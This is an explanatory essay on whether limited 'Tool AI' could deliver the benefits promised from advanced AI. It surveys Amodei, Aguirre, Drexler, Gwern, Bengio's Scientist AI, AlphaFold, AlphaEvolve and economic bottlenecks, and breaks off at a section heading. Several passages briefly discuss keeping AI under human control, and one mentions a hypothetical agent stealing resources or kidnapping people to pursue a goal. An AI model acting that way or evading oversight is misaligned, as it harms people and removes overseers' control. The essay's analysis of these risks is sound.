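# Whether limited AI can deliver the benefits promised from advanced AI

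## What advanced AI is promised to do, and the claim that limited AI would be enough

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) expect systems far more capable than today's to bring large benefits, including cures for diseases, faster growth in poor countries, cheap energy, plentiful food, better schooling and quicker scientific discovery. Some researchers and campaign groups reply that limited AI would be enough for most of these benefits. Limited AI means any AI that its designers or the law keep below superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

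The disagreement matters for whether governments should adopt capability restrictions, rules that limit how large, general, autonomous or accessible an AI system may be. If limited AI can deliver nearly all the promised benefits, the public would lose little under such rules, but otherwise the rules would delay or prevent treatments and income that people would have had without them.

Whether limited AI would be enough depends largely on which kind of AI is meant. A specialised system, or narrow AI, is built for one task or field, such as predicting protein shapes or the weather. A general assistant handles many kinds of task but acts only when a person asks, and the person decides what to do next. An autonomous agent is a general model that plans and carries out long tasks with little human direction. The same model can serve as an assistant in one product and an agent in another.

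### The promised benefits

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei (2024), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is one of the most detailed accounts of what developers hope for. It describes the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, assuming everything goes right. He concentrates on biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. His central forecast for health is that, with powerful AI, biologists could make in 5 to 10 years the progress that would otherwise take them 50 to 100. For the developing world, he names economic growth of 20% a year as a scenario to aim for. He mentions energy, robotics and manufacturing only as further items on what he calls an extremely long list of applications. He presents all of this as educated guesswork that could easily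 be wrong.

These forecasts are about what Amodei calls powerful AI, which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can do anything on a computer that a person working remotely can, including ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people. It works autonomously on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines used to train it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 10 times human speed would put in as many hours of expert thought in a year as 10 million people. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that such a system could come as early as 2026. No system that existed then had produced any of the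 results he forecast.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind share the general expectation, writing in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) promises "transformative benefits" along with significant risks. AGI is a loose term for AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. The paper deals with a more specific level, Exceptional AGI, which equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers find it plausible that such systems will exist by 2030. They also consider plausible a feedback loop, taken from economists' growth models, in which AI automates research and development, this research produces more and better AI, and that AI automates still more research.

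Both accounts come from companies that sell AI. Amodei raised this problem himself, saying he had said little about AI's benefits partly because AI companies that advertise them can sound like propagandists.

### Three properties that designers can limit

A designer or regulator can limit an AI system's capability (how well it performs), generality (how many kinds of task it handles) or autonomy (how far it acts without human direction). The best-developed proposal for limited AI, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), is based on these three properties. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He calls for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building Tool AI instead. The ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, defines Tool AI as AI that stays under human control because no single system combines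 high capability, generality and autonomy.

The table gives an example of each combination. The examples with only one property and the question-answering "oracle" come from Aguirre. The driverless taxi and the unreliable errand agent are additional examples.

| High on | Example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | A bot that bids in auctions |
| Generality | A small language model |
| Capability | AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go |
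| Capability and generality | An "oracle" that answers hard questions on any subject and takes no action |
| Capability and autonomy | A driverless taxi |
| Generality and autonomy | An agent that runs on a weak language model, attempts any errand and often fails |
| All three | Full AGI, superintelligence, and powerful AI in Amodei's sense |

Systems with two of the properties have wider uses than systems with one, but Aguirre thinks they also carry more risk and need serious effort to manage. He does not claim that tools are safe. In his comparison, a chainsaw can injure its user, but unlike a pet tiger, it has no inclinations of its own.

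The AI systems of late 2026 occupy most of the table. Protein-structure predictors and weather models belong with AlphaGo. The leading general models are harder to place because their developers sell them in two forms. In a chat window, such a model is close to the oracle, because a person reads each answer and decides what to do with it. As an agent that writes and runs software for hours, the same model is near the region that Aguirre wants to keep empty, and it stays outside mostly because it still makes mistakes that a good professional would not. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that most AI systems kept people closely involved in their operation, but that description has become less accurate as agents have spread.

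Tool AI also requires what Aguirre calls meaningful human control. People should make the important decisions themselves. Where a system acts alone, its makers should guarantee the limits of its action, with a justified estimate of the probability of failure, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. He hopes that mathematical proof can eventually supply such guarantees. At present it works only for fairly short programs and simple properties, so a powerful autonomous tool with a proven limit remains a research goal. A nearer possibility is a composite system, in which several AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can monitor. The whole system may be general and highly capable even though no component comes near AGI.

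### The argument that tools suffice

Aguirre defines intelligence as the ability to plan and carry out activities that bring the future more into line with a set of goals. More intelligence is therefore valuable to anyone whose goals are well chosen. Aguirre accepts that containing AI means giving up some benefits, but claims that "we may lose surprisingly little".

He begins with the AI that people already have. Current models can interpret a question or task and work out what it would take to answer or complete it, and he thinks people have only begun to use this ability. If he is right, the benefits of AI would keep growing for years after developers stopped making models more capable. This is a good reason to expect much from limited AI, but it doesn't show how much more stronger models would add. Stronger models might also be easier to put to use, since they could need less adaptation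 to each laboratory or office.

Aguirre points out that some of the most capable AI systems are much narrower than the general models that cause most of the excitement. They recognise speech, generate images, model scientific phenomena or play games. These systems outperform humans at their own tasks and need so little computation that they stay well within the limits he proposes. He grants that their narrowness can leave them with odd weaknesses in unusual cases, and adds that many designs lie between fully narrow and fully general.

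Shah and colleagues use similar evidence for a different purpose. They say that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's specialised system for predicting protein structures, has an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. They use this to help show that AI capabilities are not limited to human level. The two readings are compatible. AlphaFold shows that a specialised system can surpass every expert at one step of research. Other steps remain, such as choosing which protein to study, designing the experiment and testing the resulting drug, and the example does not settle whether people or machines should do them.

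Aguirre argues that people should do the research, with AI as their tool. The world already has nuclear physicists, he writes, so better nuclear physics does not require an artificial one. To speed up medicine, he says, society should give biologists, chemists and medical researchers powerful tools, which they want and will use. He would rather help millions of talented people than fill a server farm with a million digital geniuses. He also proposes that the US government make a national investment in AI for science, which the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health would run together.

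This is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that the supply of experts does not hold research back. Tools raise each scientist's output but do not create more scientists. A million artificial researchers could do something tools could not in fields slowed by a shortage of skilled people, but they would add much less where the constraint is slow experiments or lack of money. The constraint varies from field to field, and Aguirre's general argument cannot establish which one applies.

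He concedes that tools would take longer to deliver "immortality and the cure to all diseases" and that this delay is a real drawback, though he doesn't estimate how long it would be. He argues for accepting the delay because medical advances would be of little use if AI-driven instability ended in global conflict or the collapse of society, and because humanity could still build AGI later if some great benefit turned out to need it.

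Aguirre thinks Tool AI would cause problems too, and his answer to whether people can manage it is "a clear...maybe". Capable tools could help criminals make chemical weapons, imitate real people in scams, and hold attention with content tailored to each viewer. He expects them to displace a lot of labour over a period of years even if nobody builds AGI, and thinks some form of universal basic income or basic assets will probably be necessary. These harms count against the benefits of limited AI. His cautious optimism also depends on the tools staying comparable in power to the most advanced systems of March 2025, when he was writing. Developers have since released considerably stronger models.

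### Later versions of the proposal

Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technologies, turned the idea into a scenario in *AI Pathways*, released in August 2025. *AI Pathways*, which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote after interviews with experts and several rounds of comment, describes two possible futures up to 2035. In one, the world builds powerful tools to extend human abilities and pursues little general or agentic intelligence. The other concerns decentralised and defensive technology. Foresight Institute also worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, on questions, open until 2030, about milestones in each future.

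Foresight Institute has stated the premise of the Tool AI scenario in two ways that are easy to confuse. On the *AI Pathways* site, it writes that narrow AI could achieve many of the hoped-for benefits of AGI. In its launch post, it writes that advanced, tool-like systems with limited agency could do so. Someone who accepts the scenario may therefore be accepting a claim about narrow systems like AlphaFold, or a much weaker claim that also covers general assistants, including the strongest chat models on the market.

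The scenario is a thought experiment. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* offers both futures for critique and stress-testing, without predicting or endorsing either. Contributors to the Tool AI scenario include the economist Anton Korinek, researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Aguirre, but Foresight Institute warns against reading the scenario as their official position.

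According to the scenario report, nearly every expert the project interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. A reader who commented on the launch post found this surprising, because only one of the 39 people who answered his own survey on the same forum had voted to ban AI agents. A project member replied that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that leaves the option of AGI open, and might have reacted differently to a permanent arrangement. That seems a fair explanation. Both results record what small groups of people would like to happen, so neither is evidence about benefits.

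Aguirre returned to the subject in May 2026 with a series of essays, *A Better Path for AI*. According to a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the series, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he describes races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence, and argues that these races concentrate power and weaken human agency. He wants purpose-built tools under meaningful human control instead, with legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

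Donline (2026), a blog by a supporter of the campaign, carried the announcement of the series on 12 May. The announcement lists four components. A framework linking autonomy to responsibility would give companies a market incentive to build controllable tools instead of autonomous agents. Tiered assurance would require more oversight of systems with more capability and risk. Governance of computing power would prevent the development of superintelligence, and a description of Tool AI would show that the alternative can compete economically. The third component relies on training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, or on similar measures of computing power.

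The series builds on the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose first principle is that humans stay in charge. Its signatories expect controllable tools to help create "unprecedented health and prosperity", according to the preamble reprinted in Sharing4Good's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The 2026 proposals go further than the 2025 essay by saying how a government might steer companies toward tools, but both depend on tools being able to deliver the benefits. According to the announcement in Donline, the limits on computing power leave beneficial AI development "wide open". That can be true only if the benefits do not come from the systems that the limits rule out.

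### Why developers want all three properties together

*Machines of Loving Grace* came out five months before *Keep the Future Human*, but its definition of powerful AI shows why a developer would doubt that tools are enough. Each property that Aguirre wants to keep apart from the others contributes to what Amodei's powerful AI can do.

Autonomy matters because of speed. A research project involves thousands of small decisions, and if a person has to make each one, that person becomes a bottleneck, or what economists also call a weak link, and sets the pace of the whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of analysis and 100 hours of human review. An AI that does the analysis 100 times faster cuts the total from 200 hours to 101, which makes the project only about twice as fast. To go much faster than that, people would have to hand over part of the review as well.

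Generality matters because research projects combine many different kinds of tasks. A system that can read the literature, write the code, order the materials and run the equipment does not have to wait for a person to carry results from one tool to the next. Shah and colleagues argue that even AI with no more than present human abilities could achieve things qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish, if enough instances ran fast enough. They also see no fundamental obstacle that would stop AI capability at human level, and so no natural point at which the gains would end.

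Shah and colleagues also give a reason to think that limits have side effects. Removing a dangerous capability from a model altogether is one way to make it safer, but they report that nobody has yet managed this reliably and that it may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. For example, the knowledge that helps someone misuse chemistry overlaps with what chemists use in their work.

The developers themselves raise two considerations on the other side. First, Amodei allows that the response time of the physical world may limit powerful AI. If a ten-year project includes six years of waiting for patients to respond to a treatment, even instant thinking leaves those six years. Such delays reduce both what AGI can deliver and its lead over limited AI, since both have to wait. Second, Shah and colleagues write that supervision becomes harder as the gap between a system and its overseer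 widens, especially at machine scale and speed, and they plan to use AI to help supervise AI. The extra speed comes from removing people from the chain of decisions, which is also what worries Aguirre. He and the developers disagree less about what autonomy does than about whether people can make it safe in time.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

The claim that limited AI would be enough can be about how much limited AI adds to a world without it, what share of the gains promised from advanced AI it delivers, or how much later than advanced AI it delivers them.

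A made-up example shows how they differ. Suppose that a field of medicine has 60 treatments left to discover. From 2030 on, researchers find one a year without AI, three a year with limited AI and six a year with advanced AI. By 2040, the totals are N = 10, L = 30 and A = 60, respectively. Limited AI has added L − N = 20 treatments, tripling the total medicine would otherwise have. Its share of the possible gain is (L − N)/(A − N) = 20/50, or 40%. By 2050, the totals are 20, 60 and 60, so the share has risen to 100%, but limited AI has completed the list ten years later than advanced AI would have. It is therefore true that limited AI tripled the number of new treatments, that it missed most of the possible gain as of 2040, and that it achieved all of it by 2050.

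The example favors limited AI because it assumes that people with tools would eventually find every treatment. If they could never find 20 of the 60, the share would never reach 100% and the delay for those 20 would be endless. Advocates and developers disagree partly about how many such cases exist.

The writers in this debate often address different questions. Aguirre's point that people underuse current models is about what limited AI adds. His "surprisingly little" is about what share of the promised benefits limited AI can deliver, and his concession about cures is about delay. The declaration's signatories look forward to unprecedented health, but they discuss only what tools add, and tools could add a lot while delivering a small share of the promised benefits. Amodei's forecast for medicine is mainly about time, since he expects AI to bring about in 5 to 10 years discoveries that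 people would otherwise make over a longer period.

Of the three, researchers can directly test only what an existing system adds. They can run a randomised trial, which assigns people or groups by chance to receive a treatment or not, so that researchers can credit any difference in outcomes to the treatment. For example, a hospital could give an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its wards and compare patients' recovery with that in the other half. Researchers can't test the share and the delay this way because both involve a comparison with advanced AI, and no patients yet have access to superintelligence. Estimates of those two have to combine measurements from present systems with assumptions about bottlenecks.

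All three answers depend heavily on what "limited" means. On the narrowest reading, it covers only specialised systems, so the case for limited AI has to rest on what systems like AlphaFold can do alongside human experts. Aguirre's wider reading would permit general oracles, and general systems "at human but not superhuman level", which includes much of what today's general assistants do. The widest reading covers everything short of superintelligence, including today's autonomous agents. It could even include the Exceptional AGI that Shah and colleagues are preparing for, because a system can match the 99th percentile of skilled adults without greatly exceeding the best humans.

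The more broadly limited AI is defined, the more of the promised benefits it can deliver, but the less the argument about safe tools applies to it. An advocate who counts today's general models as limited AI can cite their scientific results as evidence, but then also has to show that people can control those models. If an autonomous agent finds a new drug, that is no evidence that specialised systems could have found it.

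## When a specialised system can do the work of a general one

How much of a general model's work specialised systems can do depends more on the problem than on the AI. A specialised system can surpass every expert on problems that have a clear question, a way to measure success and plenty of data. Many other problems lack at least one of these, so people have to work on them unaided or with a general model.

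### What a specialised system needs

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, use the experience of police forces, which were early users of specialised systems, to explain how developers build them. Developers first define the task, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same face. They then collect labelled examples, in this case pairs of photographs with the right answer. A loss function measures how far the system's answers are from the right ones, and training adjusts the system's weights to reduce that error, so it aims directly at accuracy. Because the task has bounded inputs and outputs, developers can also calculate how often the system errs and look for the cases in which it does.

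Where labelled examples are scarce, a simulator can sometimes produce them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016 by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, describes how this worked for AlphaGo. The program reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a computer can generate as many correctly labelled games as its owners can pay for, but few other subjects have a simulator that matches reality exactly.

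The examples also have to cover the cases that matter. Go programs that learned only from human games had serious trouble with ladders, a kind of chase that experienced players abandon early because it ends badly for the side that runs. The game records contained hardly any ladders, so the programs had little to learn from. Gwern gives another example, in which a large collection of random robot arm movements would probably include no successful grip, and adding more of them would not teach a system to pick something up.

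Relins and Birks write that each new specialised system needs good labelled data, an established method and specialist engineers, and that any of these can be a bottleneck. They see this as an advantage because it keeps the number of systems small enough for regulators and auditors to examine. It is also a disadvantage for anyone hoping to get the benefits of advanced AI from specialised systems, since every new problem needs its own project.

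### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but working out the shape by X-ray crystallography or electron microscopy can take months or years.

Predicting a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids suits a specialised system unusually well. The input is a string written in a 20-letter alphabet, and the output is a list of atomic positions. Researchers can measure success by comparing the prediction with a structure determined by experiment. They have also deposited such structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. The archive held about 170,000 structures when Google DeepMind trained the version of AlphaFold that became famous in 2020.

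In CASP, a regular blind test of protein structure prediction, organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures have been solved but not published. AlphaFold's median score in the 2020 round was 92.4 out of 100. Researchers informally regard a score of about 90 as competitive with experimental results.

When a user enters a sequence, AlphaFold searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one position survives more easily when the other compensates for it. A neural network combines these patterns with estimates of the distance between each pair of positions, refines both over repeated passes, and turns the result into coordinates. The system therefore learns from millions of sequences without known structures,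 as well as from the labelled examples in the archive.

AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely the local prediction would match an experiment. Biologists generally rely on predictions that score above 90 and avoid interpreting stretches that score below 50. A separate estimate covers the position of one part of the protein relative to another. Two parts can each score above 90 even when their relative position is very uncertain, so a user who checks only the first score can easily misjudge the protein's overall structure.

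In 2022, Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as experimenters had solved. Crystallographers now often start from a prediction, because X-ray measurements leave out part of the information needed to work out a structure, and a good first guess helps to recover it. Electron microscopists fit predicted parts into blurred images of large protein assemblies. Other biologists look at a predicted shape before deciding which experiment to run. All of them still do experiments, but the predictions save them time.

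AlphaFold's predictions leave out several things that biologists want to know. The database usually gives one shape per protein, although many proteins switch between shapes as they work and some stretches have no fixed shape at all. A low confidence score may reflect this disorder or a lack of evidence. The 2020 version also left out the metals and small molecules that many proteins carry, and it was not trained to predict how a single mutation affects stability. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can model DNA, RNA and many small molecules. Neither version can show whether blocking a protein would help a patient, which matters a great deal for finding drug candidates.

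AlphaFold's success at one step of research is only limited evidence that specialised systems will succeed at others, because it learned from protein structures that publicly funded laboratories had spent almost fifty years collecting. Where no comparable archive exists, researchers must first run the experiments to create one, which takes time.

### Problems without a good target

A problem can look well posed and still have the wrong labels. Some police forces and courts use systems that estimate, from a person's history, the probability that they will reoffend. These systems learn from criminal justice records, which, as Relins and Birks point out, frequently reflect historical inequality. Arrest records also leave out offenders who were never caught. A system can therefore predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about who reoffends.

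Other work has no agreed right answer. Two good summaries of the same evidence may have almost no sentences in common, and a summary can mislead by leaving things out even if everything in it is true. Relins and Birks describe this as a problem of construct validity, meaning that people cannot measure a quality they have not specified. They also cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code written by general models was often unfit for use even when it passed automatic tests.

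Much of science is like this. A biologist deciding which of ten odd results deserves a year's work has no list of past decisions marked right or wrong. One could train a system to predict which papers other scientists will cite, but citations are a poor measure of whether the work was worth doing. In medicine, the labels may be clear but slow to arrive. Gwern's example of a tool is a classifier that learns from chemical structures and a record of which became useful drugs. Each new label requires clinical trials, so the data grow slowly however well the classifier learns.

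A general model does not make these problems measurable. Relins and Birks think the lack of an agreed standard makes general models very hard to evaluate, and they recommend that police forces stop using them in operations until better evidence exists. A general model can still produce a draft or suggestion for an expert to judge. This is useful when judging the output is much quicker than producing it, but of little use when the expert would have to redo the work to check it.

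### The case for generality

There are also too many tasks in a modern economy to create special-purpose software for each, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 in a passage quoted by Gwern. The work would take so long that some tasks would change before it was finished. General models avoid most of this work. According to Relins and Birks, applying an existing model to a new task takes little more than writing a prompt.

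The argument for general systems is convincing for small tasks and less so for large ones. A protein predictor that millions of biologists can use is worth years of engineering, but nobody will spend years on a system that tidies up one laboratory's data. The promised benefits may depend mainly on a few large problems, and if so, specialised systems could deliver many of them. But the small tasks still have to be done, and a scientist who spends half the week on them has less time for the large problem. Someone must also notice which specialised system is missing and build it. A general assistant that writes code and cleans data makes that work easier, so general models are likely to increase the number of specialised ones.

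Generality also allows transfer, where learning in one area improves performance in another. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discusses a Google translation system that handled many languages in one model. The system linked pairs of languages through what appeared to be a representation of meaning independent of any language. Transfer of this kind helps most where a subject has little data of its own. Drexler concludes that a translator may need broad knowledge of the world but can still do nothing except translate. This supports the advocates of specialised tools, although the broad training may cost as much as training a general model.

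Gwern's essay argues for autonomy as well as generality. It compares Tool AIs, which compute answers for people to act on, with Agent AIs, which act on their own. He expects agents to outcompete tools in the market, partly because human checking becomes a bottleneck once the software is fast.

He adds that human checkers can make results worse. In advanced chess, a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. As the programs improved, the human contribution shrank, and from around 2007 human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games. However, chess is about as well posed as a problem can be, and chess programs are specialised. The example suggests that people may become superfluous in such tasks, but it gives no reason to think that a general system has to replace them.

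Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools. One of his arguments is that an agent can always choose only to answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. This is true of the best possible systems, but a laboratory has a limited budget, and Gwern grants that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train.

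Gwern's main argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a material melts at an unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If a system tests temperatures at random, it will need on the order of 1,000 tests to find the melting point to within a degree. If it chooses each test itself, it can start at 500, see whether the material has melted, and keep halving the range. About 10 tests are then enough, because halving the range 10 times divides it by 1,024. In general, the number of tests falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error as a fraction of the range. Real problems rarely allow gains that large, but Gwern cites similar results from statistics, including trials that can stop early with a fraction of the usual number of participants.

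Yet a few lines of code can halve a range of temperatures without any planning ability. Gwern counts almost any choice that a system makes as agency. His examples include attention mechanisms, which let a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others, and automatic searches for better network designs. AlphaFold uses attention throughout but is plainly not an autonomous agent. Gwern's evidence supports letting specialised systems choose their own data and experiments. It offers much less support for the view that research needs general models that pursue long tasks on their own, which are the systems Aguirre wants to rule out.

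### Drexler's services

Drexler expects people to want AI that can do almost anything, but he denies that this requires a single system that can do everything. In his comprehensive AI services model, each service performs a bounded task, such as reading scans or proposing molecules, and only the collection as a whole is general. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can grow to meet unforeseen demands.

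A set of specialised services needs a way to send each task to the right service. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors, or lists of numbers, and training a neural network to place each task close to the services that suit it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

Real systems represent each task and service with tens to thousands of numbers, but two are enough for a made-up example. Suppose the task is (0.8, 0.6) and the two available services are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their similarities to the task are 0.8 and 0.96, so the task goes to the second service. This is practical on a large scale. According to Drexler, by 2019 a search algorithm could find the 100 nearest of more than 10 million vectors in milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a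 slower service that trains a new system for it. If that also fails, a broader research service would look for new designs and data.

Drexler applies the model to biomedical research. He argues that curing cancer consists of many jobs, which separate services could do. Some could model cells, design experiments, manage projects and compare proposals, while others could look for faults in their work. Nobody would need to order a superintelligent agent to cure cancer, an order that others had worried might lead it to steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. People would keep control over spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical use. Laws and institutional rules usually require this already, so an autonomous agent would have to wait for the same approvals.

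That answers Gwern's point about human checking for the parts of medicine that need approval anyway, but not for the thousands of small decisions in between, such as whether to repeat an odd measurement. Drexler would give many of these decisions to services that coordinate other services. The more decisions these services make, the more the whole collection behaves like an agent. Drexler acknowledges that no clear line separates safe services from dangerous agents, and that services working together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

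He thought it would be surprising if one network design turned out to be best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating. But developers have since built general language models that can each translate, write code and interpret pictures. His framework can accommodate this, since it allows for both broad and narrow services, but assembling many narrow parts has been less important in practice than he suggested.

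Drexler's proposal also gives less support to capability restrictions than it may seem to. He expects the services to become superintelligent, and he concedes that they would make it easier to build the unified agents he considers unnecessary. He thinks people will probably build such agents unless someone actively prevents it. He argues that superhuman ability does not have to take the form of a single agent, but his report does not try to settle whether services of merely human ability could deliver the promised benefits.

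### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a broadly capable system without goals that explains what it observes and does not act. The paper sets out a research plan, so it contains no results from a working version.

The design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability, which is higher if the theory predicts the data well and lower if it is complicated. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so 10 extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. The inference machine is a neural network that answers questions by averaging over the theories.

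Suppose that the world model gives theory A a probability of 80% and theory B 20%, and a chemist asks whether a compound will block an enzyme. If the chance is 90% under A and 10% under B, the answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The same probabilities can be used to choose which experiment to run. Testing the compound would raise the probability of A to about 97% if it blocks the enzyme and lower it to about 31% if it doesn't. A test for which both theories predicted the same result would not change the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues think that a system without goals could design good experiments this way, whereas Gwern treats designing experiments as work for agents.

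Bengio and colleagues take several precautions against the system acquiring goals by accident. It learns from a fixed set of data and receives no reward for changing anything in the world. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Users can also ask it what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer, so that it can't make a prediction come true by announcing it. They admit that agency might still emerge in unexpected ways and that the question needs more research.

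They also explain how someone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its own outputs and new observations back into the next question. Research projects work in much the same way, since each experiment depends on what the previous ones found. With a purely non-agentic system, people have to read each result and decide on the next question themselves. If that takes an afternoon and each experiment takes three months, the delay hardly matters. In an automated laboratory that runs hundreds of tests a day, the person would soon be the slowest part of the process. Doing without agents would therefore probably slow research least in fields with slow experiments, such as clinical medicine, where patients take months or years to respond.

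Like the question-answering oracle in Aguirre's scheme, Scientist AI would have high capability and generality but little autonomy. It fits less well with his limits on computing power. Bengio and colleagues want a system that becomes safer and more accurate with more computation, and their strongest guarantees hold only as computation grows without bound. A strict cap on training compute could therefore keep such a system from becoming trustworthy. They also hope to use it to help build superintelligence more safely, so they see the restraint on agents partly as preparation for that.

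### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most direct way to compare general and specialised systems is to give both the same task. Google did so in 2025 with TxGemma, a language model that can answer many kinds of question about molecules, proteins and diseases. Its developers tested it on 66 prediction tasks that matter for drug development and compared each score with the best published result from a specialised model. TxGemma did better on 26 tasks and about as well on another 24, while the specialised model was clearly ahead on the remaining 16. Google had trained TxGemma further on data from this field, so it was less general than an ordinary assistant, though still broader than the specialised models. A company that needs the best answer on one of those 16 tasks would still want the specialised model, but a laboratory that needs many kinds of prediction might well prefer to run a single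 model.

All 66 tasks had known answers. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on problems where the best answer is unknown but a computer can score any attempt. A person supplies a starting program and a scoring program. Google's general model Gemini proposes changes to the starting program, the scoring program tests each new version, and Gemini then builds on the better ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a well-known method from 1969 needs 49. Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

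AlphaEvolve searches without human direction, but it can only change code within a problem that a person has defined. Gemini's broad training in programming and mathematics made up for the lack of an archive of solved examples like the one behind AlphaFold, but AlphaEvolve still needed a reliable way to score its results.

Mathematics has a clear target in principle, since a proof is either valid or not. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) explains why checking is harder in practice. Papers in some fields run to more than a hundred pages, and referees do not always check every line. Mathematicians rely partly on what the paper calls smell, an early impression of whether the author understands the subject. This works fairly well for human authors, whose bad proofs usually show other signs of trouble. AI-generated proofs can look flawless and still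 contain an elementary error, such as claiming that all odd numbers are prime. The same systems sometimes produce a strange but correct argument for a difficult result.

One solution is to use a formal proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a precise computer language. At the time of the paper, in March 2026, translating an ordinary proof into such a language took about five to ten times as long as writing the original, although researchers were working to automate the translation with AI. AI-written proofs should therefore not be counted as established theorems until they have been checked. A person still has to read any proof that has no formal version. Even when a proof passes a formal check, a person has to confirm that the statement in the computer language is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

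Lean is a specialised system of an old-fashioned kind that applies fixed rules. Klowden and Tao observe that developers often make AI more reliable by surrounding it with independent tests and verification, rather than by directly improving its grasp of the subject. The general model supplies ideas and the narrow program rejects the bad ones. This looks a lot like the division of labour Drexler had in mind, except that the model is far more general than he expected.

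Klowden and Tao also note that mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. They want to know which step was crucial and whether the same idea would solve other problems. If a machine produces a valid proof that nobody understands, an engineer who needs only the result loses nothing, but mathematicians have less to build on.

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. In February 2025, Google presented AI co-scientist, in which several agents based on Gemini propose and criticise hypotheses, then rank them in a tournament. Researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. Its leading hypothesis, that they borrow tails from a range of viruses, matched what the team had found in years of experiments but not yet published. However, the team had published an important part of the answer in 2023, so the system had something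 to build on. The researchers had also chosen a question that they already knew was worth asking. A tournament between copies of a model can show which idea the model rates most highly, but the evidence that this idea was right came from the team's earlier experiments.

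## How much the economy gains when only some tasks are automated

Even the best specialised systems take over only some of the tasks in a job or research project. The amount limited AI can add to prosperity therefore depends on how much total output rises when some tasks become almost free and the rest cost as much as before. Economists who study automation generally find that the gain is modest while people still do a substantial part of the work, and becomes very large only when machines can do nearly everything.

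### Weak links

In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded after launch because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold and leaked. Improving any other part of the shuttle would not have saved it. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of economic development after the seals. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same idea to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer does a calculation at once, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

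When a product becomes much cheaper and people want only a little more of it, they spend a smaller part of their income on it. Products that are hard to improve then take up a growing share of the economy, and their slow progress holds back overall growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and showed that it can prevent explosive growth even when machines do almost all tasks.

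Farming fits this pattern, since its share of the economy has fallen toward zero as machines have taken over the work. Computers fit it too. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom but has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same period, but its price fell even faster.

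### The bottleneck formula

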